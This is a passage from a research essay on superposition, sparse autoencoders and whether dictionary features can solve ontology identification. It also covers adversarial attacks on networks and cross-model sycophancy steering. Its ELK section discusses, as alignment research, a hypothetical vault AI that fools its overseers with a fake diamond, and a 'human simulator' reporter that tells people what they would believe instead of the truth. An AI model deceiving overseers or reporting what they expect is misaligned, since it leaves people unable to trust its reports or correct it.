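The definition by Engels and colleagues, with one added condition, now fits the evidence best. They define a feature as a property of the input that a network represents in one or more dimensions and that does not split into independent or mutually exclusive parts. A single direction is the simplest case. The added condition is that the network's later computation depends on the feature. Engels and colleagues list the purely statistical nature of their definition as a limitation. The condition matters because a circular representation may play no role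 in the task at hand, as in GPT-2, and a component with little variance can determine the answer.

It is still unclear how many features need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues were surprised to find so few interpretable examples, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them. The definition also leaves open how to describe the weekday case. Prieto and colleagues would describe the weekdays as correlated one-dimensional features where others see a circle, and the clusters found by Gupta and colleagues are consistent with that description. Bhalla and colleagues prefer to treat the curved shape itself as the basic unit, because a flat space that contains a curve also contains many points the network never uses.

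Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, start from sets of data points rather than directions. They define a concept as such a set because people interpret a latent by looking at the examples that activate it. "Tuesday" would be the set of all activations on Tuesdays, whatever its shape. One or more latents learn the concept to the extent that the region where they are all active matches the set. This gives a simple description of absorption, in which a general latent misses part of its set, but Zhang and colleagues tested their theory only on artificial data. The definition also has the same problems as those considered in 2022. If any set counts, "cat or car" is a concept, and if only sets that people understand count, the definition excludes anything AlphaFold might have learned that chemists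 don't know.

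## How much of the concept came from experiment

Anyone who offers superposition as an example of a concept formed by experiment needs four premises:

1. Before 2022, researchers had only a loose idea of superposition.
2. The toy experiments added content that nobody had derived.
3. The resulting concept guided work on real models.
4. It also explains things that nobody designed it to explain.

None of these holds without some qualification.

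### What existed before 2022

Elhage and colleagues write that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea", and the word is also older than their work. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formal definition that Paul Smolensky gave in 1990, under which a network uses superposition if its representation of two things together is the sum of its representations of each. In one image model, for example, adding the activation vectors for an elephant and a pink ball gives roughly the vector for a picture of both. This is close to what researchers now call the linear representation hypothesis. Smolensky's definition doesn't require more features than dimensions, since perpendicular directions can be added too, and it doesn't involve interference.

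Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field introduced to neuroscience in 1996, describes each data point as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. The dictionary can have more directions than the data have dimensions, so this part of the mathematics existed before the toy-model experiments. But neuroscientists usually treat biological neurons as the sparse code for a stimulus. Elhage and colleagues instead treat the features as the sparse code and the network's neurons as a compressed mixture of them.

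Compressed sensing supplied the conditions for recovering features from such a mixture when their directions are known. It also has sharp transitions between successful and failed recovery, which resemble those in the 2022 phase diagram. However, its decoder can be any algorithm, while a network layer has only weighted sums and a ReLU. The theory also gives no reason to expect that training would make features overlap rather than drop some of them.

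The closest precursor is work by Arora and colleagues on word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Elhage and colleagues know of no earlier reference to superposition in artificial neural networks. Under a simplified model of how text arises, Arora's team proved that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly the sum of the vectors for its meanings, each weighted by how often that meaning occurs. If "tie" referred to clothing three quarters of the time and to a drawn match otherwise, its vector would be about ¾ of the clothing vector plus ¼ of the match vector. They then recovered the meanings by sparse coding. In this account, though, the mixture comes from how people use a word, and the proof doesn't involve a network with fewer dimensions than features or a nonlinear step that removes false signals.

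Neuroscientists had also long discussed distributed codes, in which many neurons together represent something. Elhage and colleagues point out that the term covers two ideas. Take sixteen stimuli, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. One code could use eight neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour. Another could use four on/off neurons, which have 2⁴ = 16 possible states, and assign one state to each stimulus. People call both codes distributed, but only the second represents the eight shapes and colours with fewer than eight neurons. Separating the two ideas helped form the concept and required no experiment.

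Before the toy-model experiments, several precursors of the concept were already precise, and some came with proofs. Their application to features inside trained networks was still loose. Olah and colleagues had guessed in 2020 that a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity, but nobody had shown that ordinary training produces overlapping features, or worked out when it would.

### What the toy experiments added

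The obvious objection to crediting the toy experiments is that the researchers put the features and their linear form in by hand. This is true, and it means that the experiments can't take credit for the idea that features are directions. Other results have different origins:

| Result | How researchers arrived at it |
|---|---|
| Each feature is a direction, and the directions add up | assumed from the start |
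| A linear network represents no more features than it has dimensions | earlier theory, confirmed by training |
| A network with a ReLU overlaps features if they are sparse | training, with calculations to explain it |
| Sharp boundaries separate the possible outcomes | training, and a calculation in the same paper |
| Features form pentagons, tetrahedra and other shapes | a surprise in the training results, partly explained later |
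| The dimensionalities of the features add up to the number of dimensions | training, then a derivation by an outside reader |
| Two features can merge into one direction even if they are uncorrelated | a calculation by an outside reader |

Several of these results have derivations. Every fact about such a small network follows from its equations and training procedure, so in principle someone could have derived them all without experiments. A derivation therefore doesn't show that the experiments were unnecessary, and it is more useful to ask what led people to look for the results.

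According to the paper's notes on who did what, Nelson Elhage noticed that a curve of dimensions per feature kept flattening at certain values. Chris Olah then defined the dimensionality of a single feature, and Elhage and Nicholas Schiefer investigated the geometric shapes. The idea that a feature can have a fraction of a dimension to itself therefore came from an unexplained pattern in a plot. This is probably the clearest case of an experiment producing a concept in the theory's development.

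The researchers also noticed that the dimensionalities tend to add up to the number of dimensions. Fred Zhang, then a PhD student at Berkeley, explained why in a comment on the paper. A simplified version of his argument assumes that the features are spread so evenly that the squared components of all the *W*ⱼ along any direction add up to the same number *c*. The denominator in the formula for dimensionality is then always *c*, so *D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖²/*c*. Adding up *c* over *m* perpendicular axes gives the total squared length of all the feature directions, so that total is *mc*. The dimensionalities therefore add up to *mc*/*c* = *m*. For the pentagon, *c* is 2.5, the total squared length is 5, and the five dimensionalities of 2/5 add up to 2.

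Tom McGrath also found mathematically that a network can store two uncorrelated features as a single sum. Elhage and colleagues, who ran the experiments, replied that they hadn't realised this was possible.

The geometry was the most surprising experimental result, but it has carried over least well. Elhage and colleagues most expected the overlap of sparse features to generalise, and compressed sensing had made that overlap plausible before the experiments. Both points weaken the argument that the concept came from experiment.

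Compressed sensing shows what a good decoder could recover, but it took the toy-model experiments, and the loss calculations that accompanied them, to show what ordinary training does with a crude decoder. The experiments therefore formed the theory in a narrower sense than the title suggests, by turning a possibility into a conditional claim about training. They also produced some striking geometry, though its relevance is uncertain.

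### Whether the concept led to sparse autoencoders

Researchers had extracted sparse, readable codes from learned representations for years before 2022. Klindt and colleagues list examples, many of which tested whether people could spot the word that doesn't belong in a group. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues raised precision on this test from 46% to 92% by replacing ordinary word vectors with sparse ones. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues raised accuracy from 57% to 71% with sparse coding. Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2017, and Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to every layer of the transformer BERT in 2021.

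Both the tool and its application to transformers predate the toy model, so someone could plausibly have scaled up the work on BERT without knowing the toy model's results.

The researchers who developed sparse autoencoders for interpretability say that the toy model motivated their work. In a comment published with "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge write that the paper's results and "the strategic picture it paints" inspired them. They also started with artificial data, as the paper had. Bricken and colleagues likewise said that the 2022 theory motivated their dictionaries.

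These statements are good evidence of what actually happened, though they can't show what would have happened otherwise. The toy model also gave researchers a new reason to use the tool. Most of the earlier studies aimed to make representations easier to read. If superposition is real, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions might recover the features that the network itself uses, which is a much more ambitious goal. (It is also the goal that sparse autoencoders have had most trouble showing they meet.)

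The concept also led some researchers to try a less fruitful approach. The sharp transitions in their toy model gave Elhage and colleagues hope that a network might be able to avoid superposition completely. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer then trained toy models without polysemantic neurons, and suggested that, at least in some limits, this might not reduce performance. Jermyn and other researchers later gave up on this approach for language models because of a problem with the loss usually used to train them, which had not appeared with the squared error used in the toy models.

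In 2022, Elhage and colleagues also expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which can have more neurons because they run only part of the network on each input. This suggestion is still open, and Shi and colleagues found no direct test of it.

Overall, the premise about guidance is well supported as history. The stronger claim that sparse autoencoders needed the toy model is not.

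### Scaling laws

If a concept explains something its inventors weren't thinking about, it is less likely that they just tailored it to the original puzzle. For superposition, a possible example is neural scaling laws, the regular way a language model's loss falls as the model grows.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, adapted the toy model to use up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and varied the number of dimensions *m*. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. For strong superposition, they made the weight decay negative, which pushed every feature's vector toward length one and made it harder for training to drop features than in the 2022 experiments.

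When the network represents only the *m* most common features, its loss comes from the ones it leaves out. If the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, the total frequency of the missing features falls roughly as 1/*m*^(α−1), and so does the loss. For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. With other frequency patterns, the loss may not follow a power law.

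When a network of width *m* represents every feature, the loss comes from interference, which depends on the squared overlaps between feature directions. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/*m*, because the *m* squared components of a unit vector add up to 1. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss, almost regardless of how common the different features are. In the toy model, this held for a wide range of frequency patterns, but not when feature frequencies fell very steeply.

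Liu and colleagues then fitted the exponent for four families of open language models and got 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1. At that rate, doubling the width reduces the part of the loss that depends on width by 47% instead of 50%. The gap is more than twice the stated uncertainty, so the prediction isn't exactly right, but it is close for such a simple model.

The fit is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because Liu and colleagues treat the tokens in the vocabulary as the features and examine only the final step that turns activations into token scores. In Llama 3 8B, that step has 4,096 dimensions for more than 128,000 tokens, so some overlap is unavoidable unless the model ignores nearly all of its vocabulary. As Shi and colleagues point out, the analysis doesn't measure the intermediate layers, where the disputed features are. The 1/*m* rule also follows from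 the geometry of random directions, without the toy model's account of why training produces overlap. Scaling laws also have other proposed explanations, such as larger models learning more skills.

### Adversarial examples

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples. Without superposition, the weights from all the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they are more like (1, *ε*, −*ε*, *ε*, …). Most features are absent from ordinary inputs, so the small weights rarely matter. But an attacker can change many features slightly, each in the direction that makes the false signals add up.

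Elhage and colleagues tested this with attacks one tenth the size of an average input. The networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. A rough calculation that ignores the ReLU and the biases suggests why. The strongest attack of length *λ* changes an output by *λ* times the length of that output's row of weights. For *n* evenly spread features with directions of length one, the squared length of that row is the number *c* from Zhang's argument, which here equals *n*/*m*. The squared error is therefore *λ*²*n*/*m*, which is proportional to the number of features per dimension.

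The researchers were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other good explanations exist. But they expected that if it were a major cause, making a network robust should mean giving up some superposition, and so some performance. Attacks might also transfer between networks if correlations in the data determine which features overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether the arrangement of features affects how often attacks transfer between networks. They trained small classifiers that had to pass their inputs through a narrow layer. As correlations in the data constrained the arrangement of features more tightly, the share of attacks that transferred between independently trained networks rose from 5% to 98%. When the layer had as many dimensions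 as there were classes, the feature directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This is strong support for the theory, because the prediction came before the test and could easily have failed. However, the result applies to artificial data and to features that the researchers defined as the output classes, and their evidence from larger image models is less direct.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. This would explain why the alterations usually look like noise to people, because the attack targets many features that share only their overlap with the intended one. In their toy models, the number of features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability, and that number fell when they trained the networks to resist attacks.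 For ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they could only show that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of robust versions more accurately. Shi and colleagues note that this could have other causes.

Training against attacks doesn't always reduce superposition, however, according to Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They estimate an effective number of features from the share *p*ᵢ of total activity that each sparse autoencoder latent accounts for:

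*F* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Four equally active latents give *F* = 4, while four with activity shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues measure superposition by dividing *F* by the number of neurons. On simple tasks with plenty of capacity, adversarial training increased this ratio while robustness improved. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, the ratio decreased.

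This counts against the simple prediction from 2022, but perhaps not as strongly as Bereska and colleagues suggest. *F* measures how evenly activity is spread over the latents. It doesn't directly measure how much the feature directions overlap, and a network could represent more features while arranging them so they interfere less. The measure is also subject to the problems of sparse autoencoders, although it closely matched the known answer in toy models.

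The fourth premise has fairly good support in small networks where researchers control the number of features and dimensions. But nobody has yet shown how much of the vulnerability of ordinary networks comes from superposition.

### Verdicts on the episode

Some critics within AI safety think that interpretability researchers gave new names to old problems. They argue that work on polysemantic neurons and superposition overlaps with research on disentanglement, which trains networks to represent separate factors, such as lighting and rotation, in separate dimensions. They say that the safety community's isolation caused confusion and duplicated effort, and that its members overlooked useful methods. Others reply that groups often study the same topic under different names, and that anyone who alleges rediscovery should identify the earlier published result.

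The criticism fits the essays of 2017 and 2020 better than the toy-model paper, which discusses disentanglement at some length. Elhage and colleagues argue that disentanglement research often assumes a small number of important factors, whereas superposition concerns a great many rare ones that matter only collectively. They also suggest that superposition may be one reason disentanglement is difficult. The distinction seems fair, though it doesn't excuse neglecting methods that could have helped. However, the critics haven't pointed to an earlier result showing when training makes features overlap.

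One participant in the forum exchange *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* makes a more basic complaint, that interpretability researchers created the puzzle themselves by proposing that each neuron might represent a single thing. On this view, someone who had simply expected neural networks to be hard to take apart would have done better. The participant accepts that sparse autoencoders often find directions that roughly match human concepts, but doubts that the research supports a much stronger claim. That is a reasonable summary of the evidence from sparse autoencoders, but the complaint is too harsh on the toy model. A general expectation of difficulty wouldn't have led anyone to predict that clean and polysemantic neurons can occur in the same layer, or that sparsity affects how many there are of each.

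Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) give the most favourable assessment in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, where they treat the path from the toy model to sparse autoencoders as an example for future research. They praise the short route from concept to tool, the use of ideas from compressed sensing, and the pace of the work, which they say took under a year. They also acknowledge shortcomings. For example, the linear representation hypothesis is only approximate, and "feature" meant an entry in the data in the toy model but a dictionary direction in sparse autoencoders.

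In their account, a theoretical hypothesis came first and the toy model then verified it. This gives experiment a smaller part than the history of the geometry suggests, but it fits the earlier work well. They admire the tight loop between theory and experiment, so even this favourable account gives little support to crediting experiment alone.

Greenspan and colleagues want to repeat the sequence with renormalisation, a physics framework for describing a system at increasingly coarse scales while tracking which details still matter. They propose a toy model trained on data with a known hierarchy, followed by a general tool for real networks. Ideally, the tool would bound how much the discarded details can affect a model's behaviour, which sparse autoencoders don't do. The toy model and the tool are still only sketches, so without a second case we can't yet tell whether the work on superposition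 succeeded because of its method or because of a fortunate choice of problem.

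## Whether features help with ontology identification

Even with a complete list of a model's features, researchers would still have to work out which ones correspond to things people care about. Ontology identification is the problem of finding that correspondence and keeping it when the model's representation of the world changes. Alignment researchers were discussing this problem before the toy-model experiments of 2022. Dictionaries of features seem like an obvious tool for it.

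### The diamond maximizer

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. It describes an AI whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI also has unlimited computing power, which sets many other difficulties aside.

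Suppose an AI's programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They give the AI a model of the world in which every atom is an object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. They can then easily program the goal as a count of the type-6 objects that are bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects.

Now the AI discovers nuclear physics. If it switches to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, there are no type-6 objects left to count, so every possible future gets the same score. If the program allows only models made of atoms, the simplest one that fits the evidence is a universe containing an enormous computer, built from atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the simulation.

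A sensible person would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would carry on as before. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that no candidate formula for it is known. The step also requires a value judgment. Carbon-14 bonds in the same way as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so someone has to decide whether it counts. The article compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that make us value people.

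### A reporter that describes what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses a version of the problem for trained networks. "Latent knowledge" means information inside a model that its outputs don't reveal. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI chooses a sequence whose forecast people would like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The forecast would still look perfect.

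To forecast the video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the swap somewhere in its activations. ARC therefore wants to train a second network, the reporter, to read those activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply training answers only for cases they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

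- The **direct translator** finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and expresses it in human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when people are fooled, which is when a correct answer matters most. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies them.

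Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to favour the translator and found a counterexample to each. One was to penalise complicated reporters, because the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while translation can become more complicated without any obvious limit as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that fit the video.

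### How features might help

A sparse autoencoder looks promising here because nobody trains it on human answers, so training doesn't push it towards imitating them. It could also make translation simple. If the diamond has its own latent, the direct translator only has to read one number, and a penalty on complexity would favour it. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Dictionaries find units of the model's own ontology.
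2. Those units match human concepts in both directions. The "diamond" latent is active only on diamonds, and on all of them.
3. The match survives when the model's ontology changes.
4. People can combine the matched concepts into descriptions of whole situations, such as "the diamond never left the vault".

We can test these by imagining a dictionary trained on the vault's predictor, with a latent that people have labelled "diamond" after looking at the scenes where it is most active. Because this is a thought experiment, the evidence has to come from language models and games.

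### What the features should stand for

John Wentworth, the critic of tangible but easy research mentioned at the start, is cautiously positive about the first premise. He writes that if dictionary learning builds on the toy models, at least some of the work of "discovering the ontology" has been done. But he questions how well the toy results generalise and whether dictionaries capture what the toy models showed.

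He also asks what the features should be interpreted as. This is clear in the toy model, where each direction stands for an entry in the data that is usually zero. If dictionaries work for the same reason, their latents should stand for things in the world that are sparse in that exact sense. Someone then has to check which human concepts are sparse in this way.

Diamonds are probably a sparse feature, because most scenes contain none, but temperature is not, because everything has a temperature all the time. A dictionary of sparse features could therefore describe one part of a model's ontology well and an equally important part badly.

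The earlier evidence was mixed on whether latents are the network's own units, since the latents found depend partly on dictionary size and random starting weights. In the vault example, a larger dictionary might replace "diamond" with separate latents for loose stones, rings and display cases.

The model may also have no such unit. In one of ARC's examples, the predictor records what is at every position in space. Answering "Where is the diamond?" then requires searching all the positions, although the record fully determines the answer. In another, the translator has to check whether two particular variables are equal. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which people wouldn't recognise the model's units as abstractions. A dictionary would return latents in all these cases, and some of those latents would probably look readable.

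### Natural abstractions and the "stop" neuron

Researchers disagree about whether a model's units should match human concepts at all. In 2024, Wentworth wrote that he thought his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, was over natural abstractions. This is the hypothesis that different minds learning about the same world converge on roughly the same concepts, and Wentworth is much more optimistic about it than Yudkowsky. In Wentworth's deliberately simplified version of Yudkowsky's view, a capable AI's concepts would be so alien that even if its goal were to keep humans around, it would keep something that fitted its own idea of a human rather than ours.

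Yudkowsky's reply was less extreme. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects an AI's concepts to differ more from ours when they are about actions, and the most when they depend on a mind's own workings. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand", because an AI may have nothing like human effort. Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use that concept internally as people do. So both would probably count "diamond" as an easy case. Yudkowsky counts human values among the hard cases, and success with diamonds would be little evidence of success with those.

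One commenter thought sparse autoencoders had settled the question in Wentworth's favour. Most of the latents from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were concepts obvious to a human, which the commenter found unsurprising in models trained on human text.

Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 study, disagreed. He replied that many people heavily overrate how explainable latents are, and that a latent's description is only accurate if text that fits it also activates the latent. His team had found a neuron in GPT-2 that seemed to detect the word "stop", but most instances of "stop" didn't activate it. It turned out to detect phrases such as "don't stop" and "won't stop". That neuron had another simple description, but Gao thinks many latents may have none. The replies treated the dictionary results as weak evidence.

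I'd side with the replies, because the commenter's evidence mostly concerned one direction of the match.

### Synthetic diamonds and convincing imitations

We can use synthetic diamonds to test whether the "diamond" latent responds to everything it should. They are made of carbon atoms bonded in the same way as in natural diamonds, so the diamond maximizer should count them. But a more specific latent for laboratory-grown stones might absorb them and leave the general latent inactive.

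Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, checked how often this kind of miss happens. They gave a language model example texts that activated a latent, but no written description of the latent, and asked for ten similar texts. They repeated this for each latent and measured how many of the new texts activated it. Most of the latents they tested from a million-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B did well. Of 1,347 that seemed highly interpretable, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

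Human judges looked at a sample of the new texts that had failed to activate the latent and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for the real examples themselves. The quality of the new texts therefore did not explain the failures. The share of unreliable latents may be higher than the results suggest, because the researchers had to exclude about four fifths of the latents they sampled, mostly for being rare or for needing longer context. Wider dictionaries also did worse on average.

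A convincing imitation tests whether the latent responds *only* to diamonds. Here the choice between translator and simulator returns as a choice between latents. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for real diamonds and another for whatever looks like a diamond:

| Scene | Latent for real diamonds | Latent for looking like a diamond | Label people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| diamond in plain view | active | active | diamond |
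| empty pedestal | inactive | inactive | no diamond |
| convincing imitation | inactive | active | diamond |

Anyone who chooses the latent that best fits human labels will choose the wrong one. Representing appearance also helps a camera predictor, since its task is to forecast images.

People could separate the two latents for any trick they can devise by planting fakes themselves and using their own knowledge as the correct label. Christiano and colleagues considered the same idea for reporters. Their counterexample is a reporter that reasons as well as the best-informed human. It would pass every such test and still miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows. A dictionary has one advantage over a reporter, because it can offer only what is already in the predictor's activations, whereas training can build a human simulator into a reporter from nothing. This advantage is smaller for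 a model trained on human writing, because what people would believe is very useful for predicting what they write.

### Concepts shared between models

If different AI models converge on the same concepts, that is some reason to expect them to converge with humans too. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported similarly arranged latents in different language models, though measuring the models' "true features" was outside its scope.

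In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model had its own reading and writing directions, but the latents and their descriptions were shared. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. When each model selected latents independently, the strengths of the shared latents were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of latents that had been trained separately and then matched.

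This shows that the models can share a dictionary, but not that they had the same units to begin with. During training, the method selected one set of latents for all four models and rewarded latents from one model that could reconstruct another's activations. Ognev and colleagues limit their claim accordingly and note that researchers dispute how far models converge.

A steering experiment in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) gives better evidence. It used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Without using the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken first found a direction that made Llama 3.1 8B sycophantic. They then picked the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it and took a weighted average of those latents' directions in Qwen3-8B. Adding this average to Qwen made it sycophantic in much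 the same way. Training the crosscoder had not involved the sycophancy direction, so this result is hard to explain unless the two models' concepts correspond to some extent.

The features of Qwen and Llama don't correspond completely. A crosscoder trained on both models found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken had reserved a fixed share of the latents for each model alone, so the method can't measure how much of the two ontologies differs.

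Ordinary crosscoders tend to overstate what models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found many supposedly shared latents whose directions in the two models had almost no similarity. Low similarity alone doesn't rule out a shared concept, because separately trained networks can represent the same concept with unrelated directions.

All these language models learned from human writing, much of it probably the same. Their agreement could come from that text and might not extend to a system that learned differently.

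### Chess concepts that people lacked

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters.

They did not use a sparse autoencoder. For a given position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

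*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activation vectors for the better and worse lines. The hope is that *v* represents the reason for the choice.

The researchers kept only the vectors that could be used to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those vectors were not clearly easier to build from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games.

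The grandmasters first solved puzzles that illustrated the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but the numbers are small and the puzzles varied in difficulty. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions, so some of the gain may come from getting used to its style. The researchers did make this comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from the concept puzzles than from other positions. For one concept, which involved playing for space despite having less material, a grandmaster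 found the right move before the lesson and missed one afterwards.

So people can probably learn some concepts that an AI has and they lack, and a mismatch between ontologies need not be permanent. But in this study, an answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters could improve by learning to predict that move without anyone establishing exactly what the concept was. Similarly, someone could learn to predict when the vault's "diamond" latent is active without knowing whether it tracks diamonds or their appearance.

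### After a change in physics

If the predictor then learns new physics, its weights change, and the old "diamond" latent may read a direction that no longer means anything, much like the count of type-6 objects. A more efficient way to represent diamonds could have the same effect, and according to Arbital, an AI would probably find one long before it learned what diamonds are ultimately made of.

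One reason for optimism is that the concept may be stable even if its representation isn't. A former colleague recalls that Yudkowsky seemed fairly hopeful about this because the idea of carbon atoms in a diamond doesn't go away.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when such stability is guaranteed. (Their "latent" is an unobserved variable in a probabilistic model, not a unit of a sparse autoencoder.) Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with quite different variables. Alice's variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

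- **Mediation:** once the variable is known, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to determine the variable.

The temperature of a gas is roughly natural for two distant parts of it. You can work out the temperature from either part, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the detailed motions in one part from those in the other.

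If Alice's variable is natural, Bob's variables determine it, provided that they also account for everything the two observations have in common. This is because both observations contain the value of Alice's variable. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. Bob could always use *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone as his variable, so each must determine Alice's variable for the guarantee to hold.

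The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose a stone is equally likely to be diamond or glass, and someone tests each half once. If each test is right 99% of the time, one result reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.08 bits. Bob's variables then leave at most twice that, or 0.16 bits. If each test is right only 90% of the time, the limit is 0.94 bits, which is so close to the original 1 bit that the guarantee is almost worthless.

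Bob can also stand for a future theory. If nuclear physics makes the same predictions about the two halves of the stone and explains why the halves agree, "diamond" must still be a function of the variables in nuclear physics. This is a reason to expect that some concepts survive a change of ontology, and the reason comes from mathematics rather than experiments on networks.

However, the theorem doesn't show that an AI has a "diamond" latent. It guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation could be extremely complicated, and the theorem gives no method for finding it. In the 2024 exchange, Wentworth described an AI that models the world directly as quantum fields. Its model would contain people who talk about diamonds, but its own calculations would not use the concept. Such an AI could pass an exam by predicting which answers the grader would mark as correct, as the human simulator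 does.

The conditions also fail where ARC's problem is hardest. They require Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but the vault's predictor is useful because it predicts things people can't. And if the two observations are camera images that look the same whether the diamond is real or fake, neither image determines which it is. So "real diamond" is not a natural variable for those images, although "looks like a diamond" may be.

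The experiment by Ognev and colleagues is again the closest to rebinding a dictionary. They froze the shared latents and attached new models by training only new reading and writing directions. Reconstruction was nearly as good as with a separate dictionary, and the old descriptions could be kept. But the method relies on giving the old and new models the same text. It would transfer "diamond" using ordinary examples, which may not settle how to treat carbon-14.

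A direction can also change its meaning without retraining. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, so the probe couldn't just track which answer the model was about to give. Then they replayed a conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious. The probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the model's consciousness it classified the factual answers as non-factual. The same reversal happened after a conversation about chakras in which the model eventually calls itself a god.

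Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model believes. When a prompt had two copies of a model argue about consciousness, the probe readings switched back and forth with the speaker, and openly fictional stories had much less effect. The study used probes, so it doesn't show directly that dictionary latents change their meaning. But people who interpret latents usually also assume that a direction means the same thing throughout a text. The effect was stronger in larger models, with little change in the 4-billion-parameter version, so the match may not get more stable as models improve.

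### From concepts to whole situations

Even if every latent matched a human concept, the owner of the vault would still need to know how the concepts fit together, which a list of labelled objects doesn't show. If an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, their order makes no difference. With features only for "guard", "robber" and "locks up", a scene in which the guard locks up the robber would have the same vector as one in which the robber locks up the guard. Capable models can tell such scenes apart, so they must have further features for who does what, or spread the information over several tokens.

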